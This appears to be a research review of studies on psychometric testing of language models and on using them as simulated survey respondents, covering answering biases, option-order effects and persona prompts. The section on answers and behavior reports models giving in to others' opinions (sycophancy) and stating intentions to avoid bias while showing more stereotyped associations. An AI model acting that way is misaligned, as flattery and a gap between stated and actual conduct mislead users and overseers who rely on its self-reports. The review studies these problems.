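Personality tests often include reversed items. "I worry about things" measures neuroticism directly, and "I keep my cool" measures it in reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might answer 4 and 2. A respondent who simply prefers high numbers might answer 4 and 4. On the first item alone, the two look the same. With F as the average answer to direct items, R as the average answer to reversed items and m as the midpoint of the scale, the team estimates

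trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

The worrier has a trait score of 4 and no bias. The other respondent has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

The team gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who scored high on direct items tended to score low on reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. For the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Bias explained 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

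A test without reversed items hides this, because a model that always prefers high numbers appears very consistent. Across 29 instruments, including gambling tasks, the models appeared less consistent as the share of reversed items rose (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). Researchers can therefore change a model's profile by choosing different items.

Most of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and half had no more than 7.5 billion, so the 81–90% figure mainly describes small models. The ten proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models, showed about half as much bias on average as the open ones, but still more than people.

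The study did not include the BERT-type models of 2024, whose answers came from a different procedure. But a preference for the low end of the scale would produce low scores on nearly every value, so that result in particular needs checking with reversed items.

Researchers have continued to profile models anyway. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) applies 11 inventories to 22 models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that nine models had distinct profiles over repeated tests in English and Chinese. This does not refute Meyer and colleagues. They found that each model's bias is also fairly stable, and a model that consistently chose high numbers would have a reproducible profile.

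The most favorable outside result comes from Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, a separate paper with the same main title as the 2024 one. They gave four older models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, a survey on how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations are and whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon. Three models met all the validity criteria, and the fourth, LLaMA-2, failed one.

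These criteria concern patterns among the answers, and the models made no purchases to compare the answers with. All 13 items are worded positively, so a habit of agreeing would make the answers correlate. To get varied data, Li and colleagues gave each run a random first answer and showed the model its earlier answers before each new question, so a model that kept giving similar answers would also look consistent.

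Among the 248 human respondents, ease of use predicted the intention to buy much better than usefulness did (0.65 against 0.22), but in all four models usefulness was the stronger predictor. Li and colleagues still count this as agreement because all the effects are positive.

### When answers match behavior

Jung and colleagues asked models about their general attitudes and tested their behavior separately. Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore tried more specific questions, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. They tested 11 models on four tasks, asking the questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

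| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When models answered the questions and did the tasks in the same conversation, the correlation between their answers and their behavior averaged 0.40 on the first three tasks, about as high as for people's stated intentions. The Big Five predicted almost nothing on these tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive correlation overall, probably because a model's earlier answers influence what it does next while they are still in the conversation. When the team gave the models personas, their answers became more stable but did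 not predict behavior any better.

Separate conversations are the relevant case for using a questionnaire as a safety check, because a deployed model does not normally have its test answers in the conversation. The result for implicit bias also resembles the finding from Mannheim. When a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, its associations were more stereotyped. The two results are separate evidence for a similar mismatch, because Kocielnik and colleagues compared the same model under different settings, while Jung and colleagues compared different models.

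Asking indirectly may not solve the problem. Social scientists often use vignettes, short descriptions of people or situations with randomly varied details, because respondents are less likely to notice what the study is about. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), Weeber, Hinz and colleagues gave four such experiments to 11 models and to about 500 people per experiment. When asked whom they would invite to view a rental home, people rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower than cisgender men on a five-point scale. Most models trained to follow instructions rated transgender women higher than cisgender men.

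The same models still showed stereotypes in two other bias tests, so Weeber and colleagues do not believe the models really favor minorities. They think words such as "trans" trigger the polite answers that models learn in training, though they did not train models themselves to test this. Such trigger words cannot be the whole explanation, because the housing prompts from Mannheim also stated the user's race and still produced biased advice.

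It is also unclear how much a model's answers are about that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behavior better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24). Models may therefore be describing how AI systems generally behave.

### Recovering the structure of values from text

Another study from the group, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025), has a stronger result but makes a different claim. It used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, rather than asking a model for answers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

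The team embedded the 57 items of the values questionnaire from the 2024 study. In people's answers, some values go together, such as achievement and power, and others conflict, such as conformity and self-direction. Embeddings don't normally show these conflicts, because the items' similar wording ("It is important to him...") makes their embeddings similar too. The team therefore subtracted the average embedding of all the items from each one, which leaves only what distinguishes them.

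The items cover 19 narrower values. For each of the 171 pairs of values, the team compared the similarity of the embeddings with the correlation in human answers from 49 countries. The two measures correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings account for about 55% (0.74²) of the variation in the human correlations. A map based on the embeddings also reproduced the circle in which psychologists arrange these values, with power roughly opposite concern for others.

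The subtraction makes some negative correlations inevitable, because the adjusted embeddings always add up to zero. It therefore matters whether the right pairs came out negative, and the match with the human data suggests they did. The evidence for three personality questionnaires is weaker, because the team reports only that the correlations covered a wider range after the subtraction. The models may also have seen the values questionnaire and the theory behind it in training. Pellert and colleagues consider this a minor problem because they never told the models what the team was trying to reconstruct.

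The 2024 paper used the questionnaire to measure a model's values, whereas the embedding study shows which values are related in language. A model can represent the conflict between power and tolerance without favoring either, so the finding holds even if personality profiles of models are mostly artifacts. It could help researchers check a draft questionnaire before they pay people to answer it, though Pellert and colleagues say they do not aim to replace human participants.

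## Mannheim: language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, 2024 to 2026

The psychometric studies measured the models' own traits. The Mannheim team also uses models to predict how people would answer survey questions. A model receives a description of a person and a question that the person answered in a survey, such as which party they voted for. The answer that the LLM produces in place of the human respondent is called a simulated survey response. Researchers then compare it with the person's own answer.

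This gives them a clearer standard than AI psychometrics has. A model that leans left can still simulate conservatives well if it follows the description. But answering habits, such as preferring certain options, cause errors in both kinds of research.

### Estimating the public mood from tweets

In the first project, which simulated a whole population, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained on one week's tweets would answer a mood survey as the public did that week. The study, *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, combined survey data with digital behavioral data.

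The team collected the tweets of 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020, about 385,000 tweets per week. For each of the 35 weeks, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an otherwise unchanged model, to predict the next word in that week's tweets. The model was Meta's Llama 3 8B. Every week, the polling company YouGov asks about 2,000 British adults how they have felt in the past week. The team gave the model the same question with each adapter and recorded the probability of each answer, such as "happy" or "scared", to get a curve for each mood.

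Several curves closely followed YouGov's. The estimate for "scared" peaked when the government announced the first lockdown on March 23, 2020, as it did in the survey. "Happy", "sad", "frustrated", "bored" and "energetic" also had strong positive correlations with the survey, but "optimistic" had a strong negative one. A conventional program trained on tweets labeled by emotion had the same error, so the cause is probably how people express optimism on Twitter. That program did slightly better than the adapters overall, but it covered only four of YouGov's moods, whereas the adapters can be used for any question. The adapters also tracked disapproval of the government well.

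The team also tested the method by training adapters on mixtures of tweets labeled happy and sad. The probability of the answer "happy" rose almost linearly with the share of happy tweets, which is good evidence that the method detects the emotion in the text.

The match with YouGov is weaker evidence than it looks. Ahnert and colleagues rescaled all curves to the same range, so the curves show when a mood rose or fell but not how common it was. They chose training settings partly by how well the results matched the survey, so the survey was not a fully independent test. Their significance test shuffles the weeks as if they were unrelated. Moods in neighboring weeks are similar, so the test makes chance matches look rarer than they are. The period also includes an unusually large shock, and smaller changes in mood may be harder to detect.

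### Eight ways to get an answer

Later studies simulated individuals. This raises a practical problem, because language models write free text and most survey questions require a choice from a fixed list. Researchers have solved it in different ways, often saying little about the method they chose. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight such methods in 32 million simulated responses. They presented the study in July 2026 at ACL, the leading conference in computational linguistics.

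They used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The four surveys covered the 2016 US presidential election, the German elections of 2017 and 2025, and social change in the United States, with seven questions on the last topic. The descriptions included age, gender, religion and political leaning. The 2025 election is the cleanest test because most of the models came out before the survey, so its results cannot have been in their training data.

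The table shows the results for that election as average differences from the first method, one of the most popular. The individual score (F1) measures how well a method identifies each party's voters, with small parties counting as much as large ones. The group distance measures how far the simulated vote shares in groups such as women or East Germans are from the real ones, so a negative number is an improvement.

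| Method | Individual score | Group distance |
|---|---|---|
| Read the probabilities of the first word or word piece | reference | reference |
| Same, but allow only words from the options | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Same, but after the words "My answer is" | +0.06 | −0.20 |
| Make the model output one of the options | **+0.22** | −0.29 |
| Same, but with written reasoning first | +0.20 | −0.31 |
| Make the model state a probability for every option | **+0.22** | −0.30 |
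| Let the model write freely, then sort the text into an option | +0.18 | −0.31 |
| Let the model write freely, then turn the text into probabilities | +0.18 | **−0.32** |

Two methods can disagree about the same person. In an invented example, a model answers for a woman who is asked how she voted in 2016, with the options Clinton, Trump and non-voter. If it is about to write "My answer is Clinton", its probabilities for the first word might be 80% for "My", 9% for "Trump" and 6% for "Clinton". The first method ignores "My", because it is not an option, and records a vote for Trump. If the model has to fill in an answer field with one of the three options, it may well choose Clinton.

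Two methods can also agree on each person's likeliest vote and still produce different results for the group. Suppose ten people have the same description, and five voted for Clinton, four for Trump and one not at all. A model that always outputs the likeliest option produces ten Clinton votes. A model that assigns each person probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10% comes close to the group's actual shares. The team's measure of error for elections is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares, which is 0.50 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

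The three methods that restrict the output to the allowed options, or to probabilities for them, worked best overall. Making the model choose one option was usually best for individuals, and asking for probabilities was most dependable for groups. Letting the model write freely was about as accurate on some surveys but took far more computing time.

The size of the advantage depends on the survey. For individual votes in 2016, outputting one option improved the score by 0.15, but on the questions about social change the gain was 0.015 and not significant. For groups in the 2016 data, no method was significantly better than reading the first word, and some were worse. The popular method also often produced no valid answer, which counted as an error in the individual scores. Invalid answers do not explain the whole gap, because the German group results exclude runs with more than 10% invalid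 answers and still show large differences.

Reasoning did not reliably help. The team tested only two reasoning models, both from the Qwen family, with reasoning mode on and off. In the larger one, reasoning lowered the individual score by 0.03 to 0.06 on the three elections and raised it by about 0.04 on the questions about social change. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since.

Some errors are unavoidable. One respondent in 2016 was an extremely conservative, strong Republican from Texas who reported voting for Clinton, and nobody could guess that vote from the description. Ahnert and colleagues therefore used a conventional statistical model trained on the survey itself to estimate the best achievable score, and on some surveys the best methods came close to it. The result is less impressive for elections, because the descriptions include the person's party identification.

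Survey answers themselves contain errors, since people misremember or misreport what they did. In 2025 the group also simulated votes in the European Parliament, where researchers can compare predictions with recorded votes instead of self-reports.

### The order of the options

People's answers to survey questions depend on details of the format. For example, they tend to favor the first options when reading them and the last when hearing them. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested whether language models show similar biases. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They used each question in its original form and with ten kinds of changes, including typos, paraphrases, reversed options and a missing "don't know" option, and asked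 every version 25 times. The 2026 version of the study, summarized in the ACL Anthology's entry for *Georg Ahnert*, covers 18 models and 334,800 simulated interviews.

All nine models in the first version favored the last option, as did almost all of the 18 in the second. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Most models also chose the middle of the scale more often than chance would predict. Paraphrasing a question changed answers more than replacing a few words with synonyms did, and combining a paraphrase with reversed options usually changed them the most.

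The team counted how often a model gave exactly the same mix of answers before and after a change to the question. When the answer options were reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 69% of the questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 50% and Llama 3.1 8B on 8%. Larger models were generally more stable, although the small Mistral 7B reached 68%. The measure is very strict, because a model that varies its answers at random will rarely produce the same mix twice, even if the question stays the same. Small models vary more, so part of their apparent sensitivity is probably randomness. Randomness does not explain the preference for the last option, which goes in one direction.

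The models in this study answered without a description of a person, so the results do not directly show how much order affects simulated people. Outside studies from 2026 suggest that it depends on the model:

- In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, a comparison with European survey data (2026), reversing the options changed the simulated gap between age groups from 0.5 to −1.7 for a model called Terra, but kept its direction for two others. This was a small side test.
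- *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversal moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a small model.
- *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in models, found an average shift of only 0.03 when models chose from a list, and models kept nearly the same ranking. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the order of the options in half of the runs, a common precaution. This removes the advantage of any one position, but it cannot restore information lost to position bias. If a model always picks the last option, reversing the order only splits its answers evenly between the two ends of the scale.

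### How to describe a person

A persona prompt tells a model whom to simulate. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Lutz, Sen and colleagues tested how much the wording of these prompts matters. They took their prompts from 47 papers in a collection that Indira Sen and colleagues had compiled for *Missing the Margins* (2025), a review of research on how well models represent demographic groups.

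The prompts differ in how they assign the model a role and how they convey race and gender. They assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about themselves. They convey race and gender with a plain description, with labeled categories or only with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". The team tried all nine combinations on five models and 15 groups defined by race or ethnicity and gender.

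In one task the models wrote self-descriptions, and the team counted the words that were significantly more common for a group than for white or male personas. Black personas often mentioned "resilience", and personas from most nonwhite groups mentioned "heritage". Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped. Interviews and surnames reduced the number of such words in all five models. Given English prompts such as "Think of a Hispanic woman", Gemma 3 27B wrote about 70% of the self-descriptions in another language. With interviews or surnames, it wrote all of them in English.

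The differences were smaller on the other task, which used 100 survey questions. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the distance between simulated and real opinions fell from 0.14 to 0.12 when an interview replaced a direct instruction. Random answers would score 0.25. Surnames did not help this model, and an interview with a surname still scored 0.14. A surname may avoid stereotypes partly because it gives the model less information about the person, which is a disadvantage when real differences between groups matter.

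Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers. This seems to contradict *Survey Response Generation*, where larger models usually did better. The likely reason is that Lutz and colleagues read the answers from word probabilities, which *Survey Response Generation* advises against. Llama 3.3 70B was good at identifying the majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of the probability on one option, so it could not reproduce the range of opinions in a divided public. The result therefore provides little evidence about what large models can do with a better method. The use of word probabilities does not explain the models' stereotyped self-descriptions, which are a separate problem.

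The survey data had no separate categories for nonbinary or Middle Eastern people, so the team could not check simulated opinions for two of the groups with the most stereotyped self-descriptions. Researchers who want to use models to represent people whom surveys miss will often face this problem, because they have the least data on the groups for which they most need to check the results.

### Software, a workshop and the group's advice

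With so many choices, researchers can get different results from the same model and survey, and could pick the setup that gives the result they want. In response, the group developed QSTN (pronounced "question"), free software that runs a questionnaire with different wordings, option orders and answer methods. It includes an interface for people who do not program.

Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) also used *QSTN* to test whether to ask questions together or separately. They simulated 7,530 Americans who had rated their feelings toward 16 social groups from 0 to 100. With Llama 3.3 70B, asking all the questions at once brought the distribution of answers about 8% closer to the human one than asking each in a new conversation, and cut the computing time from 3 hours 22 minutes to 1 hour 35 minutes. They recommend asking all the questions at once as the default for long persona descriptions,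 but only after testing it on the chosen model, because one small Gemma model did better with separate questions.

Predictions for individuals hardly changed and were still off by about 18 points on average, a large error on a 100-point scale. A simulation can therefore describe a group usefully while being wrong about many of its members.

In June 2026 the group hosted a three-day workshop in Mannheim on AI in survey research. According to the University of Mannheim's *Shaping the Future of AI-Enabled Surveys* (2026), the workshop's aims included common standards for evaluation. Jamie Cummins spoke on how flexible analysis threatens the validity of synthetic participants, and Jens Rupprecht gave a talk titled "When Persona Prompting Fails". Strohmaier's own talk, "Towards foundation models for opinions & attitudes of the German population", suggests a more ambitious goal, a general model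 of what Germans think. Rupprecht had already presented a collection of German personas based on survey data at GESIS in October 2025, according to his *news* (2025) page.

Outside researchers are also asking whether such models are better than much simpler tools. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compares them with semantic baselines, which use the meaning of the texts without simulating a person. The models receive some of a participant's answers and predict the rest. When they were instructed to contradict the answers they had received, their agreement with the real participants became negative, which shows that they use this information. But a good match with human answers is not enough to show that a model has captured a person's outlook. Someone who supports one environmental law will probably support a similar one, and a program that only compares the wording of the questions could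 predict that too.

The group advises caution. Ahnert and colleagues recommend that researchers justify how they get answers from a model, avoid word probabilities and first try restricting the output. They see promise in using models to test draft questionnaires and fill in missing answers, but warn that using them to predict survey results directly could distort public opinion, especially that of marginalized groups. Lutz and colleagues do not advocate replacing human respondents, even with the better prompts. In a Mannheim dissertation on European surveys, von der Heyde (2025) concluded that models could supplement research with people but not fully replace it.

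Filling in missing answers is one of the more promising uses of language models in surveys, but it also raises a question of consent. Some people chose not to answer, and Ahnert and colleagues point out that they may not want a model to answer for them.
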